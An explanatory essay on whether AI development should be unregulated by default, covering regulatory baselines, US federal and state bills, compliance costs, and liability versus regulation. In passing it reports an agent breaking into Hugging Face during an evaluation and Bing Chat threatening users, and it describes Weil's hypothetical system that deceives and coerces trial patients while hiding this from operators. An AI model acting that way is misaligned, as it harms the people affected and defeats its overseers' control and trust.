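# Is "no regulation" a defensible default for AI development, and how can dangerous AI work be told from harmless work?

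## What does "no regulation" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the body of law that governs how people build and use AI systems. Much of the public argument is about building them. Some people think AI development should be left alone by default, with legal intervention only after something has gone wrong. Others want binding duties on a small number of developers before anything goes wrong, which requires a way to distinguish those developers from everyone else who trains a model.

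Someone who says that "no regulation" should be the default for AI development might have very different projects in mind, and might mean quite different things by "default". One project might be a university team of four training a program to sort photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased, using 50,000 labelled pictures and one graphics processor. Another might be a company spending several hundred million dollars on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which will write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer by itself. Hardly anyone would make the university team apply for a licence before starting work. Views on what the law should require of the company before it starts range from nothing to government permission.

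### Three uses of the word "baseline"

A regulatory baseline is the situation people assume unless someone shows good reason to depart from it. People use the term for at least three different things, and they switch between them when arguing about AI.

To measure what a rule costs and what it prevents, economists use a baseline, which is a picture of the world without the rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines, EPA (2017), define the baseline as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". The White House budget office gives federal agencies similar instructions in Circular A-4. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a research group at George Washington University, compared the 2003 circular with a proposed replacement and found that both use a "no-action" baseline and include advice to forecast what the world would look like without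 the rule.

The "no regulation" baseline is a forecast, and the proposed circular stated that if a harm is likely to grow worse over time, the baseline should grow worse too. In a made-up example, a testing rule costs AI companies $20 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a billion-dollar accident. If that chance is 1% and stays there, the rule prevents $5 million of expected damage a year, which is less than it costs. If the chance doubles every year as models improve, the rule prevents $5 million in the first year, then $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and $80 million, for a total of $155 million over five years against $100 million in costs. Both calculations use "no regulation" as the baseline, but the rule is worth adopting only in the second.

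In 2025 the White House ordered the budget office to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 one, so the no-action baseline remains in use. But nobody knows how fast the risks of AI will grow, so it seems right to follow the advice of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, by admitting the uncertainty and, where necessary, comparing a rule with several baselines.

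Lawyers tend to mean a presumption that there will be no rule unless whoever wants one makes the case for it. Such presumptions vary a good deal in strength. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records a mild one in the final 2023 text, which added emphasis on identifying and evaluating the need for regulatory action. The 2025 order's ten-for-one rule is much stronger, requiring an agency that wants a new regulation to identify ten existing ones for repeal.

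A law that regulates AI can contain a presumption against intervening. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the developer could seek a hearing at which the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and even a final order would lapse after 90 days without a new finding. The bill's standing duties carry no such presumption, since a large frontier developer would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit whether or not anyone had shown that its models were dangerous.

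The remaining sense of "baseline" is a policy recommendation to have no rules for AI development at all. The House of Representatives tried something close to this in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

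Accepting the measuring point and the presumption does not commit anyone to having no rules. An official might compare every proposal with the world without it and agree that the burden of proof is hers. She leaves the leaf classifier alone because she cannot describe how it would hurt large numbers of people. For the frontier model, she reads test results showing that it can break into computer networks unaided. She weighs the estimated damage from an attack against the cost of testing and concludes that she has met her burden. The presumption requires her to make a case for regulation, but it does not rule out her succeeding. Someone else might think that companies ought to prove their models safe and still oppose every bill on offer because the drafting is hopeless. A defender of no rules therefore also has to argue that nobody has met the burden for any class of AI development, or that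 nobody could.

### The law that applies anyway

Even without an AI statute, both projects would be subject to many existing laws. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. If the leaf classifier is used in a farming app and a grower loses her orchard because of a careless error, she can sue. Under product liability law, the seller of a defective product can be liable without proof of carelessness, although courts are still working out when software counts as a product. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of it in the United States, has warned companies that this includes claims about what their AI can do. Criminal law punishes fraud, theft and computer intrusion whatever tools the offender used.

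Export controls mainly affect the company. They restrict where advanced chips may go, and the government keeps revising them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim rule of November 16 aimed at a loophole that Chinese developers used to rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had also required export licences for certain models from Anthropic, a leading AI company.

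Little in this body of law obliges developers to look for danger in advance. Export controls restrict who may receive a chip or a model but don't require its maker to examine it. Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it occurs, gives a company a reason to be careful but doesn't require any tests. It is also unclear how far liability extends when the harm is caused by an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists two bills that would create grounds for suing the developers and operators of agents over hacking incidents. The bills' sponsors presumably doubt that existing law is enough.

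The open question is whether to add ex ante regulation of AI development. Ex ante regulation imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing, reporting or licensing. Development rules apply to those who build and train AI models, while use rules apply to those who use the models for a task. If a hospital uses a company's model to sort emergency patients, a use rule might require the hospital to keep a doctor in charge of the decision. A development rule might require the company to test the model before any hospital uses it.

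Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act makes this distinction. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risk. It would not affect generally applicable law, rules for those who deploy or use AI, or laws that protect minors. Some bills blur the distinction. HB 286, a 2026 Utah proposal, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a public safety plan, as well as a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach. The child protection plan concerns a particular use, but the developer has to write it. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

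### How developers make, test and release a model

The AI models discussed here are large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The leaf team's software shows the model a photograph, compares the model's output with the label, and calculates which way to adjust each number to reduce the error. It repeats this for all 50,000 photographs, many times over. The finished model only sorts leaves.

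The company first trains its model on a much less specific task, predicting the next fragment of text, or token, across trillions of tokens. To do this well, the model has to learn a great deal of grammar, fact and programming. The result is a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The company then turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent by training it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and by rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning).

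Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens).

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. A generous estimate for the leaf classifier would be 10^18. A processor that sustains 10^14 operations a second would finish the leaf classifier in under three hours but would need about 32,000 years for the larger model, so companies run many thousands of processors at once.

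The 10^26 figure matters because several laws and bills use it. In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, instead defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The bill also instructs the official in charge that this threshold should cover only the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk." Whether a count of operations can identify them is a separate question.

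Before release, and preferably during training too, a developer can run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. For example, an evaluator might build a mock corporate network and see whether the model can break into it. The developer then chooses how to release the model. With hosted access, customers send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can monitor requests, refuse some, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. Outsiders can fine-tune such a model for medicine or translation, but they can also train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

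An AI system can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during an internal evaluation. Two days later two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order certain powerful systems shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would seem not to cover it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, extends to development and internal use.

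### What counts as catastrophic

A development rule also needs some account of the harm it is meant to prevent. Recent US bills use the term "catastrophic risk". In the FRONTIER Act summary it is a foreseeable, material risk that a frontier model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion or more in property damage, in a single incident. (The bill's own wording is "more than" in both cases.) The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

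- It provides help that is not otherwise publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and publicly accessible information. The exclusion for public information reflects the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. The bill requires that the information be accessible from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could not use this exclusion for nerve agent instructions that are otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot.

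This definition excludes many harms. A hiring model that rejects qualified applicants because of their race may wrong thousands of people, but it kills nobody, destroys no property and works through many separate decisions. Job loss is excluded because a lost wage is not damage to property, and the text even excludes a fall in the value of shares. Fraud is mostly excluded too. The text counts theft by false pretense when a model commits it with no meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident exceeds the billion-dollar threshold. Someone who uses cloned voices to defraud pensioners one at a time would never reach it. The single-incident condition would also exclude ten accidents that killed ten people each. The excluded harms can still be serious, but the bill leaves them largely to general law and to use rules, which can at least apply to the employer who made the hiring decision.

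### Where development rules existed in December 2026

In December 2026, the European Union and California had binding rules on AI development. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and California's law on frontier developers had taken effect that January. New York's law was due to follow on January 1, 2027, and the FRONTIER Act summary lists an Illinois statute alongside the California and New York laws. Most American states had nothing comparable, and neither did the federal government, whose review of new frontier models before release was voluntary. The FRONTIER Act had not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it going to committee on July 23, and Trahan was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main federal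 attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that at a Washington panel on December 1, a Utah legislator, the head of a technology trade association and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight but argued over which level of government should provide it.

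## What is the best case for leaving AI development unregulated?

People who defend leaving AI development unregulated are defending a presumption against new rules. Almost nobody among them wants to repeal negligence law or close the Federal Trade Commission. Their best-known advocate is Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, who calls his view permissionless innovation. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies and business models without asking first, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he observes that most people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate". Defenders support this presumption with several arguments, some much better than others.

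### Rules that come too early

Thierer's main argument is about learning. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) he contrasts his view with the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures even before science has fully established what causes what. Engineers find out how a product fails largely by watching it fail, and then they fix it. A regulator who has to approve the product first must guess at the failures. Some of the resulting rules address harms that never arrive, while the harm that does arrive has no rule. He adds that bad rules tend to stay, citing a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. (An old rule may still be a good one, so the figure proves less than he suggests.)

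The EU's AI Act gives his argument some support. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by intended use and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The draft needed a new chapter on those models before the act passed in 2024, but legislators were able to add it.

The obvious objection is that trial and error only works when people can survive the error. If a farming app mistakes blight for sunburn, a few growers lose a harvest and the next version is better. But nobody wants to find out by experiment whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen. Thierer accepts this, and would reserve the most extreme precautions for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. He puts autonomous weapons in that class. He also thinks the vast majority of AI is nothing like a hand grenade,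 and he is surely right. He disagrees with people who want rules for frontier models about whether those models belong among his exceptions, and the principle of permissionless innovation can't settle that.

Waiting for a compelling case is also a problem because developers hold much of the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The paper also notes that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, so a good record can coexist with a serious defect.

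A duty to report such incidents would not have required anyone to predict that a chatbot would make threats. It would also have helped other companies learn from Microsoft's mistake, which is what Thierer wants trial and error to achieve. His argument therefore seems strong against rules on how developers build models, but it gives little reason to oppose requiring them to disclose what they find.

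### What compliance costs, and who pays

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small organisation's budget. Thierer quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful" in his testimony to the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). Suppose a law requires records and an outside audit that cost $2 million a year. A company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them. A start-up with revenue of $4 million would spend half, and a university group would probably drop the project.

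The best evidence that such costs can be large comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date, using the American trend to estimate what would have happened in the EU without the law. They reported in a 2018 working paper that the number of EU deals fell by about 18% relative to US deals, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%.

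Those numbers probably overstate the net loss. If an investor moved a million euros from Berlin to Boston, the gap between European and American investment would widen by two million. The study also covers only the first months of the law, when firms were least sure what it required.

For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the entry of new apps fell by half. The exits might not matter much if hardly anyone used those apps, but the drop in new apps is more worrying because nobody knows beforehand which app will be a hit. Using a model of the app market, the economists estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the long-run benefit they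 would otherwise get from apps. They did not estimate the value of the extra privacy.

How far the GDPR findings apply to AI depends on whom an AI law covers. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, and even to a hobbyist with a flashlight app. An AI law with a similar reach could well have similar effects. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, complained that the state's 2024 AI law would create a complex compliance regime for "all developers and deployers of AI". By contrast, the main duties in the federal draft of June 2026 would have applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That draft would have imposed no direct costs on a start-up or a university, so the GDPR studies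 are poor evidence against it.

There are also direct estimates for AI, but they are forecasts. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated what the proposed AI Act would cost the makers of "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. A company with no quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That is a serious expense for a firm of ten people and might lead it to make something else. But the estimate predates the final law, and because it covers only particular uses of AI, it gives little idea of the cost of testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Even if that testing cost $5 million, it would add only 1% to the cost of a $500 million training run.

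Regulation could still hurt small firms and universities indirectly, because many of them build on open-weight models that larger companies release. Exempting small developers from a rule would spare them the paperwork, but they would still lose access to new models if the rule made larger companies stop releasing them.

### Rivals abroad

The argument from international rivalry is older than the current generation of AI. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor McGinnis (2010) responded to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had proposed that humanity give up technologies leading to AI that people couldn't control. McGinnis thought this would never work. AI brings military advantages, so governments won't give it up alone. They can't trust a treaty either, because there are many routes to powerful AI and the research "can be done in a garage". If the United States held back, rogue nations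 would only have a stronger incentive to go ahead.

He wanted the government to fund "friendly AI" instead, meaning AI that would not decide by itself to harm people. Officials didn't know enough to write requirements for such a system, or even to define it well enough to offer a prize. So panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose among research proposals, much as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results.

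McGinnis's proposal that government fund safety research has held up better than his premise that AI can be developed in a garage. A frontier developer now needs a large data centre, which inspectors can find. The premise still holds for the leaf classifier and for anyone who fine-tunes a model that someone else has trained. But a government that funds safety research can also require testing, and it isn't clear why funding should replace regulation at the frontier when developers there can't work from a garage. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AI at or above the human level, counted regulation among the most promising options for the medium term.

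Current versions of the argument are mostly about China. Thierer told Congress that with a patchwork of state AI laws, America would harm its own position just as the race begins. *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls regulating AI to slow it down a "fool's errand" because China would take the lead, but it also calls shunning all regulation dangerous.

Both claims can be true, because some rules slow companies down far more than others. If the leading American company is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, a rule that delays each release by two weeks for testing takes away less than a tenth of its lead in the market. The rule may not slow its research at all, since the company can train the next model while evaluators test this one. A two-year national ban on training would last four times as long as the lead. The rivalry argument is therefore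 very strong against the ban, at least if China doesn't join it, but weak against the testing rule.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further by arguing that national security calls for stronger rules. He rejects the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safeguards so as to dominate AI. There is reason to agree with him about some rules. A rival that steals a model's weights can get in a day what took the developer a year, and a company racing its competitors is tempted to skimp on guarding its weights. Kolt (2024) argues more generally that AI labs are under pressure to outpace each other and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. A security requirement on all labs would slow each one slightly and protect the national lead.

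### Defences in society instead of limits on developers

The most careful alternative to restricting developers comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose economic effects arrive slowly because companies have to build products and reorganise work around it. They acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. They address misuse with a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

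They distinguish two strategies. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Resilience builds society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They reject nonproliferation, with few exceptions, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect everything that depends on it.

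Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons in a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Nuclear controls are at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI. They think well-resourced adversaries can match the best models within months.

The essay's best example of resilience is the fuzzer, a program that feeds odd inputs to other software until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found security flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Governments didn't restrict them. Software makers had better access to their own products than attackers did, so they ran fuzzers on them and fixed the flaws they found. For biological weapons, the essay suggests focusing on the steps that come after an attacker gets the information.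 An attacker with good instructions still has to buy materials and use specialised equipment, so governments can have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

The weak point of this argument is that somebody has to build these defences. Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments have done little so far and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also admit that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could knock out leading shopping sites. Even if restrictions can delay a dangerous capability by only a few months, a hospital may be able to repair its network in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that early government access to new models could also give defenders time, so they are closer to supporters of testing than the contrast between the two strategies suggests.

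It is also uncertain how far the fuzzer example generalises. A software company can patch a million computers overnight, but nobody can update human immune systems that way. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put probabilities on catastrophe because no reference class of past events exists, and that seems an equally good reason to be unsure whether defenders will keep their advantage. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

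*AI as Normal Technology* argues against licensing but supports disclosure requirements and other rules, mostly on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a "false tradeoff". They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers.

### How the position became federal policy

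American supporters of light regulation usually start with the internet. Thierer argues that the United States became the world leader in computing because bipartisan decisions in the 1990s let digital technology be "born free". Those decisions may well have helped, but the country also had a huge domestic market, deep capital markets and the best research universities. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, complain that legal scholarship has no sound theory of how law and innovation affect each other.

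The immediate worry was state legislation. A tracking firm cited by The Dispatch counted 636 state AI bills in 2024, and by September 2025 Thierer was warning of more than 1,000 pending. Most bills never become law, but a developer who sells nationwide has to follow the ones that do. House Republicans responded with the ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, supporters renamed the ban a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, added exceptions for generally applicable laws and tied it to new federal broadband money. The Senate still removed it by 99 to 1 in July 2025, in a vote forced by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee.

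The ban would have blocked state rules without putting federal ones in their place. In testimony two months later, Thierer, the leading advocate of permissionless innovation, was open to more regulation of AI development than the House majority had voted for. He asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, but also to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee those models' safety and security, and to consider "light-touch" federal rules such as transparency requirements.

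President Trump then tried to get around Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflicted with national policy and challenge them in court, with exemptions for areas such as child safety. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed a related effort by the Federal Communications Commission. In June 2026 a further order invited developers to voluntarily give the government up to thirty days of early access to new frontier models.

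The president's rhetoric hardened after the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on September 14, 2026, he dismissed the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". On September 29 he ordered the federal government to call the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", saying the new name better captured its promise.

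### Do large companies want rules in order to keep rivals out?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms steer the rules to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. This might happen in AI because a new agency would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for a few companies. Those companies might recommend a licence that requires a fifty-person security team, which they already have and a start-up can't afford.

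On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to develop new capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Trump responded two days later by asking when in history "did anyone see the Leaders of an Industry call for Regulation" that could bankrupt them. His question is hard to reconcile with the capture argument, because a rule that bankrupts the leading companies can't also protect them from competition. An opponent of regulation therefore can't make both objections to the same bill.

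The requests fit both sincere concern and self-interest. If Amodei is sincerely afraid of what the next models will do, he would ask for limits that apply to everyone, because Anthropic can't slow the industry by slowing down alone. If he only wants to protect his market share, he would still ask for those limits, because a general slowdown helps the companies that are already ahead. He might also have both motives.

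The companies' specific requests are more informative. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws with federal ones, and Meta and Google also pressed for national rules that would limit state regulation. A company would do this whether it wanted weak rules or merely a single set of rules. Support for costly requirements that exempt smaller rivals would be better evidence of sincerity, since a company trying to block new entrants has no reason to exempt them.

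Companies can also sway policy in their own favor by keeping rules away. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. These ties don't make the article wrong, any more than Anthropic's market position makes Amodei wrong. But since companies can have self-interested reasons to support or oppose rules, suspicion of their motives doesn't in general support leaving AI development unregulated. Suspicion is more useful when applied to a particular bill, where one can check who has to comply, who is exempt and who will write the technical standards.

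## When does the case for no regulation fail?

The case for leaving AI development alone fails for any class of work where a rule would prevent more harm than it costs. Let p be the chance that a class of work causes a disaster in a given year, r the share of that risk the rule removes, L the loss if the disaster happens, and c the yearly cost of the rule. The rule is worth having when

p × r × L > c.

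The left side is the harm the rule is expected to prevent each year. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, likewise defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a given period.

The answer depends heavily on which developers the rule covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mandatory testing and audits cost each developer $10 million a year, and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Covering ten frontier developers would cost $100 million a year, which is worthwhile if p × r exceeds 0.01%. If the rule covered 10,000 routine developers instead, it would cost $100 billion a year, and p × r would have to exceed 10%.

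If the duty removes a fifth of the risk, the frontier rule is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. For the broad rule, the chance must be above 50%, which would mean that spam filters and leaf classifiers cause a trillion-dollar disaster every other year, and nobody believes that. So it can be right to leave most AI work alone and still regulate some of it. The fact that 10,000 of these 10,010 developers are harmless is an excellent reason not to regulate them, but it has no bearing on whether to regulate the other ten.

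### When people disagree about the chance of disaster

Suppose three people accept all of these numbers for frontier work except p, the yearly chance of disaster. The first puts it at one in 100,000, so the rule prevents $2 million of expected harm and isn't worth $100 million. The second puts it at one in 1,000, which makes the rule worth $200 million. The third puts it at one in 100, which makes the rule worth $2 billion.

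Past data won't settle their disagreement. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing frontier AI risk, points out that even the more advanced methods in cyber insurance rely almost entirely on observed events such as insurance claims. There are no claims for a trillion-dollar AI disaster. Even without such data, rejecting the rule implies an estimate of p, which must be below one in 2,000 if the other numbers are right.

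An official who can't tell which of them is right should average their estimates, weighted by how plausible she finds each, rather than pick the middle one. High estimates pull that average up. If she is torn between the first person and the third, giving the third a 5% chance of being right is enough to justify the rule. That should also make her suspicious, because anyone could justify a rule this way by inventing a large enough disaster. Before she gives a high estimate even 5%, it seems reasonable to ask for a believable account of how the disaster would happen and some evidence that models can do what the account requires.

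Cheaper rules require less agreement about p. If incident reporting costs each frontier developer $100,000 a year and removes only 2% of the risk, its benefits exceed its cost once p is above one in 20,000, a tenth of the threshold for testing and audits. Casper and colleagues similarly think that a rule preventing companies from deploying certain models would need careful cost-benefit analysis, whereas a duty to register a large model with the government often has little downside. Incident reports would also give officials some evidence about p.

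The cost of a rule is also disputed, and paperwork may be the smaller part of it. McGinnis has since argued that regulation for existential risks "will get in the way of continued progress in AI that delivers extraordinary benefits" (quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). If the testing duty also delayed $5 billion of benefits a year, it would be justified only if the yearly chance of disaster were above 2.5%, about fifty times the earlier figure. Supporters of a frontier rule therefore have to keep delays short, even if the companies can easily afford the audits.

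### Why not rely on lawsuits?

Even if a rule passes this test, liability might achieve the same result at lower cost. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Under ideal conditions, liability leads companies to take the right amount of care without regulation. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) writes x for what a company spends on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident given that spending, and h for the harm. The amount of care that is best for society minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h. By minimizing its own costs, the company therefore chooses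 the amount that is best for society, and no official has to work out what that is.

One reason to prefer liability to regulation for routine work is that the people doing it know its risks better than officials do. The leaf team knows which diseases its photographs cover, and a hospital knows which of its classifier's mistakes would matter. No agency could write sensible technical rules for thousands of projects like these. Frontier companies also know their models better than officials do, which is a reason not to have officials dictate training methods. But these companies may not know the risks their models pose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose many contributors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argues that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. Officials can require a company to look for such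 capabilities without knowing in advance which ones it will find.

The ability to pay matters because a company can't lose more than it has. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets could spend $1 billion to cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The lower risk would be worth $5 billion to society. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so it would save only half a percent of that, or $250 million, and it wouldn't spend the money. Even a company with four times the assets would save only $1 billion, just enough to cover the cost.

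Small developers can be judgment-proof too. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank can't pay damages for a $200,000 orchard. Ordinary insurance can cover an orchard, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) states that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

Lawsuits are likely when victims can identify who hurt them and have lost enough to make suing worthwhile. The grower knows which app told her not to spray. A job applicant rejected by a hiring model may never find out why, and her loss may be smaller than her legal fees, so liability can fail for some routine AI as well. A rule on how employers use AI would address that more directly than a rule for everyone who trains a model. At the frontier, if a terrorist releases a pathogen, investigators may never learn which model he consulted. Shavell explains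 that courts can compensate for missed cases by raising damages. If only one injurer in four has to pay, damages should be four times the harm. But raising damages has no effect if the harm alone already exceeds the company's assets.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare and small, because nobody pays for a court case until something goes wrong. Regulation costs money every year, even for the thousands of developers who never hurt anyone. But lawsuits are expensive when they do happen, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Supervising ten frontier companies would cost much less than litigating a disaster that killed many thousands of people, and the courts might not be able to handle that litigation at all.

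For most routine work, then, liability is better than regulation on all four counts. For frontier work, knowledge is a mixed case and the other three favour regulation, at least for catastrophes. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that using both tools is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risk, and liability gives a weaker incentive to parties that might escape a suit or be unable to pay. A frontier company could pass every test the government requires and still have reason to fix a flaw that the tests missed, because it would have to pay for any resulting harm, up to the amount it could afford.

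### Can better liability law replace regulation?

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the strongest case for relying mainly on liability, but he doesn't think existing law is good enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could pay compensation. He wants to change the law so that companies pay for those risks in advance, through cases small enough to settle.

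Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment fails, the system deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred patients, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that expected such verdicts would have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe even though it could never pay for one.

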